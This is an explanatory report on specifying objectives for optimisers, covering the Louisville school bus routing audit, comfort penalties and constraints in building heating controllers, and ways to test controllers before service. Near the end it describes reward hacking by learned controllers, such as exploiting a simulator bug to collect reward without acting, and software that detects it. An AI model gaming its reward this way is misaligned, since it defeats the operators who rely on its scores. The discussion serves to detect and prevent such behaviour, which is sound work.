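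AlphaRoute's list had no question about whether students who use wheelchairs needed more time to board, although they generally need much more. The standard figures allow 35 seconds for a child boarding alone. If loading a wheelchair takes four minutes, the bus falls almost three and a half minutes behind at that stop, and the driver is under pressure to hurry. The district runs separate special-education routes, and staff may have passed on longer times in some other way. But the plan left special-education students at five schools without stops, and in a number of cases it did not account for equipment that the district was legally required to provide.

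The plan allowed buses to arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal, while school staff supervised the waiting students. The previous year's limit had been 55 minutes. Some district staff thought they had told AlphaRoute to allow 40-minute delays only in exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated them as generally acceptable. An optimiser will use a permitted delay wherever it saves a bus, so a delay meant for exceptional cases also needs a limit on how often the plan may use it.

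Prismatic Services do not count the missed breakfasts or the extra minutes of walking, so the size of these losses is unknown.

### Other causes

The bus plan had to support two other large changes that began on the same day. A new school choice scheme let families in West Louisville pick a school near home or one farther away, while students already enrolled could stay at their current school. Buses therefore had to serve both the old and new school boundaries. Staff had estimates that this would require 100 to 125 more routes, but they do not appear to have told the school board.

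The district also replaced two main start times with three, plus six others that each served a few schools. The extra start times were meant to let buses make more runs, but Prismatic Services found that only 17 buses served four or five start times in a morning. The change also gave drivers a more complicated schedule with more chances to fall behind.

AlphaRoute blamed stops that the district added late. After the first day, it reported that the number of stops had grown by about 5,000 since its final plan, and that nobody had updated the travel times on some of the affected routes. Prismatic Services replied that at least some of these stops corrected omissions in the plan, which had largely left out two schools and given no stops to about 1,500 students who were staying at their old schools. Its estimates for six kinds of correction add up to 5,018 stops, roughly the whole increase, but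 neither the district nor AlphaRoute could say exactly why each stop had been added. Both explanations can be right, since a necessary stop still makes a bus late if the timetable allows no time for it.

Weak management allowed the routes to go into service with their problems unfixed. The director of transportation asked to join the planning team and was refused. The district had expected to review the first routes in March, but the final routes came around 17 July, a little over three weeks before school started. Several days before opening, leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one school's leaders pointed out that some buses would come more than an hour after dismissal, the central office told them, in effect, to wait and see what happened on the first day. The district had also dropped an earlier plan to start with a small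 number of schools, which might have exposed the errors before they affected the rest.

The short boarding times made the plan look feasible. With longer ones, it would probably have needed more buses than the district could staff. The district would still have been short of drivers, but it would have discovered this in the spring, while the board could still postpone one of the changes or decide openly whom to stop transporting.

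Another input, the number of riders, made the problem look harder than it was. AlphaRoute apparently planned for all of the roughly 62,700 students who were eligible for a bus, although state figures show that an average of about 50,300 rode each day the previous year. Using some of the spare seats could have helped to make room in the schedule for realistic boarding times. The district did not routinely count riders, and one leader said it relied on "gut feeling".

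### The dispute over the audit

AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, called some of the findings untrue within days of the audit's release, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (Louisville Public Media, 2024) describes a 16-page response that the company later sent to the board. AlphaRoute denies that it overlooked nearly all the students from two schools. It also says that it delivered a finished plan in May, and that the final routes came in July because the district asked in June for an entirely new plan using new data.

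Tatia Prieto, who founded Prismatic Services and led the audit, stands by the findings. She says emails and interviews showed that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them only so staff could check stop locations. AlphaRoute also accused the auditor of a conflict of interest, because Prismatic Services also advises districts on bus routes. Prieto denies that the two firms compete.

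Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* reports that district managers agreed with 16 of 17 recommendations but accused the auditor, Prieto, of giving the board inaccurate and misleading information. For example, they disputed the suggestion that they had yet to start reworking the routes.

The argument about May and July affects how to divide the blame for the late delivery. It has less bearing on the timings, which are in the planning spreadsheet and don't depend on anyone's memory. In Louisville Public Media's reporting, neither response challenges the change from 60 seconds to 30.

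### What the district uses in 2026

For 2024–25 the district designed its routes in-house and stopped transporting students to most magnet and traditional schools, according to WHAS11. It also banned route changes between 22 July and 8 August. A district official told PBS that about 65% of the routes now matched in the morning and afternoon. Prismatic Services estimated that 80 to 90% had not matched under AlphaRoute's plan. Families lost a great deal when the magnet buses stopped, but the board voted on the cut in public, so families could know about it in advance.

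In 2025 Jefferson County Public Schools chose new software, Traversa from Tyler Technologies, for $1,193,681. WDRB, a local television station, reported that the district's own routing staff would make the final decisions and that the full rollout would be in 2026–27. The district announced "a brand-new routing system" for August 2026, with 640 routes, about 700 drivers and two extra paid days for drivers to practise. Louisville Public Media (2023) had earlier found drivers practising unpaid in their own cars.

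*Buses head out from the compound for the first day of school* (Katko, 2026) describes a smooth start. The software may have helped, but the task had also become much easier. The 2023 plan had about 115 students per bus, while the 2026 figures give 75 students per route (48,000 ÷ 640). The district may have counted students differently in the two years, but the difference is large enough to suggest far more slack in 2026.

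Input errors still happen. In late August 2026, the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth-grader's stop from the family's driveway to an unsafe road. It restored the stop less than 24 hours after a television report, according to Schanie's *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*.

### A checklist for an optimiser's inputs

An operator or auditor can use the following checks on any routing, dispatch or scheduling plan. They work best before the operator accepts the plan, with someone present who does the job every day.

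1. Compare the objective in the operator's words with the one the software uses. If a quality appears only in the first, find out whether it has become a limit, and whether that limit is at least as strict as the operator's floor.
2. Mark each number as a measurement, a rule or a guess. Measure the guesses that affect every trip, such as boarding time, and do it on busy days as well as quiet ones.
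3. For each value that changed, record the old value, the new one, who changed it, why, and who accepted it for the operator. A supplier's note in a spreadsheet is not an acceptance.
4. Add up the changes over a vehicle's whole day. Thirty seconds at a stop means little by itself, but in the invented run the combined changes came to half an hour by the third school.
5. Give separate values to people whose needs differ from the average. For a school bus, this includes wheelchair users and very young children.
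6. Set a maximum frequency for every exception. "Up to 40 minutes late on no more than 2% of runs" is a very different instruction from "up to 40 minutes late".
7. Reconcile the records. Every school should appear in the plan, and every student who needs a ride should have a stop in both directions. Use likely riders as well as eligible ones when deciding how many seats to provide.
8. Ask for results on each quality the service owes, including walking distance, ride length and time before the bell. A bus count and a chart of vehicles in use can't show who pays for the saving.
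9. Recalculate the whole day after any late change. A stop added to the first run also delays the second and third.
10. Drive a random sample of routes on the street, at the scheduled hour, in the real vehicle and with realistic pauses. In 2024 Louisville's drivers practised this way, making each stop at its scheduled time and putting out the stop arm, as WDRB reported. If a fifth of all routes are unworkable, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Add the routes with the least slack, and agree beforehand how late a trial bus can be before the operator postpones the launch.

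## Limiting the controller: penalties, constraints and overrides in building management

Louisville's bus plan limited ride length only loosely. Even with accurate inputs, an operator still has to decide how strictly the controller must maintain each service quality. Building heating is the best setting for comparing the options, because temperature is easy to measure and researchers can test different controllers on the same simulated winter.

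### Three ways to protect a temperature

Suppose an office should stay between 20 and 24 °C. Let *E* be the energy used and *D* the discomfort, measured in degree-hours. An hour at 19 °C adds one degree-hour, and so does half an hour at 18 °C. For this office, the penalty and constraint from the bus example, and an override, become:

- Penalty: minimise *E* + *w·D*.
- Constraint: minimise *E*, subject to *D* ≤ *d*, where *d* is the most discomfort allowed, often zero.
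- Override: let the controller propose an action *u*. Carry out *u* if it belongs to *S*, the set of permitted actions. Otherwise carry out the action in *S* that is closest to *u*.

In the house trial in Indiana, the controllers sent the thermostat a target temperature, and a separate override raised any target below 17 °C to 17 °C. In the notation above, the thermostat received max(*u*, 17). An override works even when the controller's calculation is wrong, but a controller that doesn't account for it may plan actions that the override will block.

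Designers often enforce equipment limits more strictly than limits that protect occupants' comfort. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on optimisers and learned controllers in real buildings. Most of the optimisers treated equipment limits as constraints, but many turned indoor temperature limits into penalties. A practical reason is that a controller can always comply with a limit on its own actions, such as a heat pump's maximum power, whereas room temperature also depends on the weather. Most learned controllers can't easily accept constraints, so their designers typically used penalties for both kinds of limit.

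### The weight as an exchange rate

Here the weight *w* is the most energy the controller will use to prevent one degree-hour of discomfort. A controller with a weight of 0.6 heats the office when preventing a degree-hour takes 0.5 kWh, but lets it get cold on a freezing day when prevention takes 0.9 kWh. A penalty therefore stops protecting people when preventing discomfort takes too much energy, which in a heated building tends to be in the coldest weather.

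The November 2026 study by Liebeskind and colleagues shows how much this weight matters. Their simulated house in Brussels has 192 m² of floor, a heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. A family of five is out from about 7 am to 8 pm on weekdays. The comfort range is centred on 22.5 °C and narrows when the family is at home. Every 15 minutes, the controller chooses how hard the heat pump works. The researchers tested the optimiser and both learned controllers at twelve weights each, from 0.02 to 2, then tested versions of all three that treated comfort as a constraint. They report averages over three two-week periods outside the summer.

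A weight such as 0.4 means little to an operator until it is converted into electricity use. In this study's units, a weight of 1 equals 4 kWh of electricity per degree-hour for the whole house, so the weights ranged from 0.08 to 8 kWh per degree-hour. At the lowest weights, the optimal plan was to leave the heating off. Discomfort then reached 2,390 degree-hours in two weeks, an average of about 7 degrees outside the house's range.

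Preventing most of the discomfort took little energy, but preventing the last few degree-hours took far more. Energy use changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, where preventing a degree-hour of discomfort took less than 0.6 kWh. Moving from the heaviest of the twelve weights to a constraint took about 13 kWh per degree-hour with the optimiser, and 25 and 75 kWh with the two learned controllers.

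Designers seldom set the weights in a controller's reward formula by asking what the occupants would pay. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of learned heating and cooling controllers, which found 68 reward formulas with weights chosen by trial and error.

### Learning a constraint through a multiplier

The designers of a learned controller need some way to express a constraint as part of its reward. The usual method is to use a weight that adjusts itself during training, called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ. At each update, the training software applies this rule and keeps the result between zero and a cap:

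λ ← λ + η(*J* − *d*)

Here *J* is the discomfort expected under the current version of the controller, *d* is the amount allowed, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If *d* is 5 degree-hours, η is 0.1 and the expected discomfort is 12, λ rises by 0.7, which increases the penalty on discomfort. If the controller then overcorrects and the expected discomfort drops to 3, λ falls by 0.2. λ settles when the expected discomfort equals the limit. The operator only has to set the limit, and training finds the penalty weight that achieves it.

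But the limit applies to an expected total over all the conditions in training. A controller can meet it by keeping a house very comfortable in mild weeks and letting the house get cold in the harshest week. A multiplier alone can't guarantee that the limit holds every hour.

The multiplier also needs a limit that the controller can meet. In the Brussels study the limit was zero, but some periods began with the house already outside its comfort range, so a little discomfort was unavoidable. Expected discomfort was therefore always above the limit, so λ could only rise. In all ten training runs it reached its cap of 100, equivalent to 400 kWh per degree-hour. The researchers had chosen that cap, so in practice they had set the weight on discomfort themselves.

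### When no action satisfies the limit

An optimiser with a strict constraint has no valid plan when every available action would break the limit, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do in that case. Liebeskind and colleagues instead gave their optimiser an extremely heavy penalty for breaking the limit. A penalty above a certain threshold produces exactly the same plan as a strict constraint whenever such a plan exists, and otherwise produces a plan close to the one with the least discomfort.

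This is a sensible default for a single quality. With several, the operator also has to specify which limit the controller should relax first. Otherwise the relative sizes of the penalties will determine the order without anyone having considered it.

The next table converts the study's energy figures to whole-house values. "Ordinary control" is a standard feedback controller that follows a target temperature. The two learned controllers use different training methods, SAC and DDPG.

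| Controller | Treatment of comfort | Electricity in two weeks (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Target temperature | 480 | 59.1 |
| Optimiser | Penalty, weight 2 | 415 | 6.5 |
| Optimiser | Constraint | 442 | 4.3 |
| Learned (SAC) | Penalty, weight 2 | 405 | 13.1 |
| Learned (SAC) | Constraint | 540 | 7.5 |
| Learned (SAC) | Penalty, weight 100 | 595 | 3.8 |
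| Learned (DDPG) | Penalty, weight 2 | 409 | 14.3 |
| Learned (DDPG) | Constraint | 530 | 12.7 |
| Learned (DDPG) | Penalty, weight 100 | 543 | 5.2 |

With a weight of 2, all three controllers used less electricity than ordinary control and caused far less discomfort. They could do both because forecasts of changes in the comfort range let them heat the house in advance. Ordinary control had no such forecasts, and about half of its discomfort occurred in the two hours after a change.

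Beyond that point, more comfort required more energy. Treating comfort as a constraint cut discomfort under the optimiser by a third for 7% more electricity, which many households would accept. DDPG used 30% more electricity to cut discomfort by 11%, and a plain penalty with a weight of 100 protected comfort much better for nearly the same energy. Conditions still left the comfort range at times under every "constrained" controller. An operator buying one should therefore ask how often it breaks the limit and by how much, since neither can be inferred from the word "constraint" in a specification.

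The simulation was generous in one respect, because all the controllers received perfect forecasts. Forecast errors could affect penalties and constraints differently.

### A price that did not protect comfort

In the Indiana house, the optimiser saved 18.1% and the learned controller 20.9%, but these estimates are too uncertain to show which was better. Mulayim and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 4.4–30.9% for the optimiser and 2.6–38.4% for the learned controller. Each estimate is based on 23 usable days, and the two trials took place two years apart. After the researchers discounted the effect of cooler rooms, the intervals narrowed to 7.3–15.2% and 4.1–11.9% but still overlapped.

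In the trial, the optimiser set its own weight for the discomfort penalty. Every 12 hours it tested a range of weights and used the lowest one that it predicted would leave fewer than 10% of people dissatisfied. A standard formula estimates this percentage from conditions such as temperature, clothing and activity. The optimiser then raised the weight by 10% for the day and cut it by 80% for the night, when the occupants had asked for a cooler house. This is a good way to set a penalty because the operator chooses a minimum level of comfort and the software works out the weight.

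Estimated dissatisfaction averaged 9.9% under the optimiser and 7.3% under the constant setting. The optimiser used almost all the discomfort it was allowed. The estimate peaked at 24.7%, which the rule permitted because it applied to an average over time.

The learned controller used a fixed penalty of $3 per degree-hour of discomfort. Electricity cost 15 cents per kWh, so the controller should have used up to 20 kWh to prevent one degree-hour of discomfort. Yet the house averaged 1.2 degrees below the occupants' average preferred temperature, and estimated dissatisfaction was about 14%.

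The $3 price had so little effect because the controller didn't use it directly to make decisions. The controller planned its heating with a separate internal formula, whose initial weights came from imitating the old thermostat. The price only helped to adjust those weights, normally once a day. To check how well comfort is protected, an auditor can observe the controller on a cold day and work out how much energy it uses to keep the house a degree warmer. This is a better check than reading the settings, where an auditor who found "$3 per degree-hour" would have concluded that comfort was very well protected.

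Some of the cooling was harmless, because the constant setting had kept the house an average of 0.4 degrees warmer than the occupants wanted. A controller could therefore save a little energy without making anyone less comfortable.

The 17 °C override applied to both controllers and protected the occupants from dangerous cold, but it didn't prevent the complaints at 18 °C. An override set for safety is too low to ensure comfort. The override also limits only the thermostat's target, so the house can still fall below 17 °C if the heating breaks down or is too weak for the weather.

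Faulty connections are another weakness. Failures in the thermostat's online service or the measuring system interrupted the learned controller five times, with about seven days lost. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the log records it as carried out, the controller learns from an action that didn't happen. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

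### Underfloor heating in Madrid

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the heating of an occupied three-storey house in Madrid in spring 2026. The researchers trained it in a detailed simulation of the house. Every half hour, it set the valves for seven heating zones and the temperature of the water from the heat pump. The researchers had tried decisions as often as every five minutes, but these brought little benefit and risked wearing out the heat pump with frequent starts. The half-hour interval is therefore a limit on the controller that protects the life of the equipment, a quality the objective leaves out.

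Its reward used an unusual penalty, dividing the cost of energy by √(1 + *C*), where *C* is the average number of degrees by which the rooms are outside their comfort ranges. When the rooms are 3 degrees out on average, energy counts half as much as when they are all within range. Comfort therefore gains weight relative to energy as the rooms get further out of range, which partly corrects the weakness of a fixed weight on freezing days.

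From 24 March to 5 April, the controller kept the rooms within their ranges most of the time. The bathroom and dressing area briefly got too warm, by less than 1 °C. The sun often heated several rooms to or above their upper limits, even though the controller had fully closed their valves. The house had no cooling, so changing the weights would not have helped, though blinds might have.

The trial provides no estimate of energy savings. The researchers did not run an ordinary controller in the house for comparison, partly because an underfloor system responds so slowly that each switch between controllers would distort the next measurements. The weather was also mild and sunny, so the trial can't show how the controller would perform in a cold January.

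The floor's slow response also caused problems when occupants overrode the controller. Those who turned up the heating felt no immediate change, so they sometimes adjusted it again, which could lead to unnecessary heating. The researchers had explained the delay, but the advice was hard to follow consistently. People who can overrule a controller need some sign that their instruction has registered and an idea of when they will notice the result.

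### How a total hides a room

The Madrid formula averages discomfort across rooms. In the whole-winter simulation, one bedroom fell as much as 2 °C below its range during the coldest months, while the other zones had only minor problems. If the other six zones are comfortable, a 2-degree shortfall in that bedroom adds less than 0.3 degrees to the average.

An August 2026 simulation shows a larger gap between rooms. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) modelled eight zones in Ben Guerir, Morocco, for a year, with a comfort range of 20 to 26 °C. They compared a fixed rule with two learned controllers, one trained with SAC and the other with PPO.

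| Controller | Energy saved compared with the fixed rule | Time with at least one zone outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | – | 46.6% |
| Learned (SAC) | 27.6% | 37.8% |
| Learned (PPO) | 2.4% | 15.4% |

By these totals, SAC used over a quarter less energy than the fixed rule and also improved comfort. But discomfort in Zone 6 came to 10,713 degree-hours over the year, compared with 4,513 in the median zone. Averaged over every hour, Zone 6 was 1.2 degrees outside its range and the median zone was 0.5 degrees outside.

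Zone 6 has eight occupants in 16 m², who warm the small space quickly, and SAC did not anticipate the rise. The reward also put too little weight on Zone 6. It weighted discomfort equally across the eight zones, so Zone 6 had 12.5% of the total weight, although it housed 23% of the occupants (8 of 35). Counting each person equally would have nearly doubled its weight.

Even then, the controller could offset a bad result in Zone 6 with good results elsewhere, unless each zone had its own limit. The designers could also penalise the worst zone more steeply, as the Charlotte traffic simulation did for the longest wait.

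The 37.8% figure counts a moment when one zone is slightly too warm the same as a moment when all eight are far too hot, so it can't show whether the people in Zone 6 were better off than under the fixed rule. To find that out, an operator needs the degree-hours for each room under both controllers.

Ziadi and colleagues also tried to prove that a controller would keep temperatures within its comfort range. They calculated that after one step, temperatures could differ from those in their simulated data by at most about 1 °C. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the range, the controller can't leave the range under the conditions that the data cover. The check succeeded only after they retrained PPO with 99% of the weight on comfort, whereas the 2.4% saving came from the version before retraining. The proof covers only temperature, and it would need repeating for a real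 building because it depends on estimates of how the simulated one responds.

### Fresh air and humidity

A controller that holds every room at 21 °C can still make the building less healthy. Many large buildings mix outdoor air with recirculated indoor air, then heat or cool the mixture. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the temperature of the mixture as

*T*(mixed) = *x·T*(outdoor) + (1 − *x*)·*T*(return)

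where *x* is the share of outdoor air. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the returning air is at 21 °C. With 30% outdoor air, the mixture is at 14.7 °C, and the system has to heat it by 6.3 degrees to bring it back to 21 °C. With 10% outdoor air, the mixture is at 18.9 °C and needs only 2.1 degrees. Closing the dampers this far saves two-thirds of the heat, and the thermostat shows 21 °C in both cases.

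The people in the room get a third as much fresh air. If their breathing had raised carbon dioxide to 400 parts per million above the outdoor level, it would eventually settle at 1,200 above. Occupants may care more about air quality than temperature. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey in two Norwegian buildings where respondents rated the importance of poor air quality at 9 out of 10 and uncomfortable temperature at 8. Two buildings are a small sample, but a controller that optimises only temperature and energy would leave out air quality, which respondents rated as more important than temperature.

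The simplest protection is a minimum opening for the dampers, based on the ventilation standard the building has to meet. The controller can always meet this limit because it applies to an action the controller takes. A fixed minimum wastes energy when the rooms are empty, so an operator may prefer a limit on carbon dioxide, which rises with the number of people. Carbon dioxide is also a proxy, and it won't reveal fumes from new furniture or cleaning products. A building could use both, with a small fixed opening at all times and more air when carbon dioxide rises.

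A controller that receives readings of a quality won't necessarily protect it. The learned controllers in Morocco and Madrid both received each zone's humidity, but their rewards counted only temperature and energy. The Moroccan simulation also left out the moisture that people add to the air.

In Madrid, indoor humidity was among the strongest influences on the trained controller's actions. The controller used humidity to decide how to heat, but was not rewarded for keeping it at a healthy level. Humidity then proved an unreliable guide in the real house, where people took showers and left the bathroom doors open, which the simulation had not allowed for. Manjavacas and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by adding sudden bursts of moisture that could spread to neighbouring rooms, but a controller trained in it would still get no reward for preventing damp.

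### Bacteria in cooler hot water

Storing hot water at a lower temperature saves energy, and a tank at 45 °C still provides a pleasant shower. But cooler storage can let the bacterium *Legionella* grow, and people taking a shower cannot tell. Inhaling the bacterium in fine droplets can cause a severe form of pneumonia.

Operators can protect hygiene by preventing the controller from changing the settings that affect it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Optimal Control of Hot Water Systems* (2018) describes a learned controller in real houses. Its designers could have included a health-related part of the hot-water system in the optimisation, but they left it out because they thought it prudent not to alter it. This gives up some possible savings but prevents an error in the learned controller from changing that part of the system.

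Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, put hygiene into the objective instead. They tested an optimiser on a 189-litre tank in an occupied house in Indiana. The heater ran without its electric backup element, so it warmed the water slowly and had to prepare for showers in advance. Every five minutes, the controller minimised the sum of three terms over the next 24 hours:

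- the cost of electricity
- a penalty of γ for each degree-hour that the water at the top of the tank was below 37.7 °C, where showers become uncomfortable
- a penalty of γ for each degree-hour that the average temperature of the tank was below 48.8 °C, where the risk of *Legionella* rises

The researchers set γ at ten times the highest electricity price in the period, which is $1.24 per degree-hour with electricity at 12.4 cents per kWh. Their figures for the tank and heat pump imply that warming the whole tank by one degree takes about 0.06 kWh of electricity, which costs less than a cent. The penalty is so much larger than the cost of avoiding it that it works almost like a constraint whenever the heat pump can keep up.

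During a long shower, the heat pump can't keep up, and cold water entering the bottom of the tank pulls the average temperature below 48.8 °C. The controller responded by overheating the tank. After some trial and error, the researchers switched off the hygiene penalty during medium and large uses of hot water and for a while afterwards. One of the two triggers for switching it off was a forecast that more than 18 kg of water (about 18 litres) would be used within two hours.

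There is a reasonable case for this exception, because the risk they describe comes from a low average temperature over a long time, and an hour after a shower matters little. But nothing limits how often the exception can apply, so in a household that uses hot water throughout the day, the penalty could be off much of the time. The triggers also depend on forecasts, so a predicted shower can switch off the penalty even if nobody takes it. A minimum average tank temperature over, say, a week would fit the risk better. The controller could still let the tank cool during a shower, but would have to make up for it later.

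A final override kept the thermostat setting between 43.3 and 60 °C, the range the heater accepts. The researchers omitted the lower limit from the optimisation because it could have left the controller without a valid plan. The override doesn't guarantee hygiene, since 43.3 °C is well below 48.8 °C.

The optimiser kept the water comfortable for 20 test days, even when the household used a lot of it four times within four hours. The researchers had to stop a five-day trial without predictive control because cold water was cutting showers short. On average, the optimiser used 37% less energy than storing the water at a constant 60 °C. The constant setting wastes energy, but it always keeps the water above the hygiene threshold and needs no forecast, so part of the saving comes from giving up a margin of safety. Measuring any resulting health risk would require tests of the water and months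 of tank temperature readings.

General satisfaction surveys can fail to reveal cold showers and are even less likely to reveal bacteria. Reyes Premer and colleagues cite a study of 191 customers whose water heaters shifted their electricity use away from peak hours. About 40% reported cold water, yet 80% said they were satisfied, mainly because of the payments and a belief that they were helping the grid.

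### How little field evidence exists

Field tests of learned controllers are rare. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 relevant papers on optimisers and learned controllers for heating and cooling, and only 4% involved real buildings. Of the 104 field papers, 14 tested learned controllers, in 23 separate tests, only three of which were in homes. Mulayim and colleagues counted 43 days of earlier trials in homes, across four studies. Their own trial lasted a month, and the Madrid trial lasted 13 days.

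Khabbazi and colleagues also judged that 71% of the field papers used methods that could make the savings unreliable. In commercial buildings, tests that controlled only some of the rooms reported average energy savings of 27%, while tests of whole buildings reported 13%. They think this is probably because when a controller lets one room cool, heat flows in from the room next door, which then needs more heating, and the test doesn't count that extra energy. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

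Short tests can also overstate savings. A controller that lets a building cool for three days draws on heat stored in the walls, which the heating has to replace on the fourth day. Among home trials, average cost savings were 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. Only 9% of the papers gave a margin of error.

After removing the doubtful tests, Khabbazi and colleagues found average energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings across optimisers and learned controllers. The savings are therefore probably real, but there is much less evidence about what occupants gave up for them.

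### What carries over to vehicles

The percentages don't carry over from buildings to buses, but several design lessons do.

Strict constraints, like minimums that every case must meet, suit only outcomes the controller fully determines. If designers make a 40-minute trip limit a strict constraint, traffic will sometimes leave the software with no valid plan, so they must decide in advance whether it should shorten the driver's break, skip a stop or run late.

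Operators can also translate every weight into terms riders would understand. A weight in a dispatch system's settings file might mean that the controller will make someone wait an extra ten minutes to save one kilometre of driving. Riders and staff can then say whether they accept that trade-off. As the Indiana house showed, the operator should also compare the stated trade-off with the controller's behaviour.

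Exceptions need as much care here as they did with the hot-water tank. A designer might switch off the penalty for cutting boarding short whenever a bus is very late, so that the controller can make up time. But buses run late most often at the busiest times, so the exception would remove the protection when the most people need it. Like the 40-minute delays in Louisville, this exception needs a limit on how often it can occur.

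Overrides have to act much faster on a vehicle than in a building. A house cools slowly, so a correction that arrives half an hour late usually does little harm. In Madrid, weak Wi-Fi sometimes delayed a valve until the next half-hourly decision, and the rooms remained comfortable. But a correction half an hour late doesn't help a passenger the bus has already left behind. The override therefore has to run on the bus, without waiting for a remote server, and take effect before the driver pulls away.

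The largest difference is in measurement. Cheap sensors can measure the temperature of every room, but until somebody records the people who couldn't board a bus, *D* is always zero, and neither a penalty nor a constraint on it has any effect. A rule about actions still works, because the operator can keep the doors open for a fixed minimum time without counting the people left behind.

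## Testing a controller before it runs the service

A minimum door time or a heavy penalty may not work as its designers expect on a real route. Four tests, each closer to live service than the last, can catch many failures before the controller takes over.

| Test | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation scored on guardrail measures | Harm to people the simulator includes | Harm to people it leaves out |
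| Search for shortcuts | Unwanted behaviour that appears in stronger versions | Faults that every version shares |
| Shadow running, in which the controller decides but people act | Bad data, forbidden commands and decisions that staff would reject | The effects of the controller's decisions |
| Staged release | Effects on real riders | Harm too rare or too slow to appear during the trial |

### Simulation with held-out measures

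A *held-out* measure is one that the simulator calculates but the training software never receives. For the bus controller, it could be the number of wheelchair users left behind. Designers should also avoid using the measure to choose between versions. If they train fifty controllers and keep the one that scores best on it, the measure has become a target too, and they need a different measure or new simulated days for the final check.

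Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, show why separate scores matter. They tried 30 rewards for a learned traffic signal at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, using three and a half months of sensor data to make the traffic realistic. They scored each controller on the average vehicle wait and the average pedestrian wait, whatever its reward. The table gives some results at normal demand.

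| Controller | Average vehicle wait (seconds) | Average pedestrian wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for less delay, with equal weights for vehicles and pedestrians | 6.4 | 849.5 |
| Rewarded for less delay, with 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26.2 |
| Rewarded for vehicle speed and few waiting pedestrians | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Standard British control that extends green for approaching vehicles | 10.6 | 38.4 |

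The first controller had the shortest vehicle waits, so an operator who looked only at vehicles would have chosen it. But pedestrians hardly ever got to cross. Their average recorded wait was 850 seconds, close to the 900 seconds they would have averaged in a 30-minute run if they had arrived at a steady rate and never got a green signal.

The reward included pedestrian waits, so they were not strictly held out. The equal weights failed to protect pedestrians, and this showed only when their waits were scored separately. Putting 95% of the weight on pedestrians cut their average wait to 26 seconds and added 1.5 seconds to the average vehicle wait.

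A good result at one junction may not carry over to a network. Rewards for average speed did best overall in Manchester. In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues tested one in a simulated part of Ingolstadt, Germany, where each junction had its own learned controller. Vehicles waited 1,282 seconds on average, compared with 163 under MOVA, a common British control system. Koohy and colleagues suspect that each controller struggled to learn because the others kept changing the traffic that reached it. Seven of their eleven rewards beat MOVA, which is a reason to simulate the whole network that the controller will run.

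They also found that their simulator omits unfinished journeys from its results, which makes bad controllers look better than they are. Suppose 100 people set out by bus. Under one controller, all of them arrive, taking 20 minutes on average. Under another, 90 arrive, taking 18 minutes on average, and the other 10 are still at the stop when the simulation ends. The results show the second controller as two minutes faster. An operator should count everyone who sets out and report separately how many never arrived.

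No scoring method can reveal harm to people who are missing from the simulation. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites a survey of 160 papers on learned traffic signals, only one of which accounted for pedestrians. Some newer work includes pedestrians. The controller in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) is penalized for every delayed person, on foot or in a vehicle, so a full bus counts for more than a car with one occupant.

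For the bus controller, the simulation needs wheelchair users who take a realistic time to board and who stay at the stop if the bus leaves without them. The operator can check this by running a deliberately bad controller, such as one that always sends the bus off after 20 seconds. If the simulation still shows nobody left behind, it cannot be used to tell whether other controllers leave wheelchair users behind.

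### Looking for shortcuts

A controller that passes the first test may behave differently after an upgrade. Designers can check for this in advance by training weaker and stronger versions and comparing them. A stronger version may have a larger network, longer training, finer actions or better information. In the pandemic simulation by Pan and colleagues, testing more of the population gave the controller better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly and the proxy showed no clear change.

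Designers should investigate when one version of a controller scores much higher on the target than another. Suppose a small version of the bus controller reaches 83% punctuality, a medium one 84% and a large one 92%. The designers should replay the same mornings under the medium and large versions to find out why the large one is more punctual. It may space the buses better, or it may be cutting boardings short.

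The gain may also come from a fault in the simulator. In the Riverraid game, Pan and colleagues rewarded some controllers for surviving without shooting. A few exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them collect reward without flying.

Equal scores across versions do not prove safety either, as the traffic controller with finer acceleration steps showed, so designers need to compare the versions' behavior as well as their scores.

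Pan and colleagues turned this comparison into a task for software. A detector receives a *trusted* controller, which people have checked and found acceptable but not outstanding, and must classify other controllers as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. One of the researchers provided the correct answers by labelling controllers according to their true reward, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 74.

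The detectors run the unknown controller and calculate, at intervals, what the trusted one would have done in the same situation. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that the two controllers give to each possible action. One measure of their disagreement is the Hellinger distance, which for a list of separate actions is

½ Σ (√*P* − √*Q*)²

in the version that Pan and colleagues use. It is 0 when the controllers agree completely and 1 when they would never choose the same action. If the trusted controller would hold a bus with a probability of 80% and the unknown one with a probability of 20%, the distance is 0.2.

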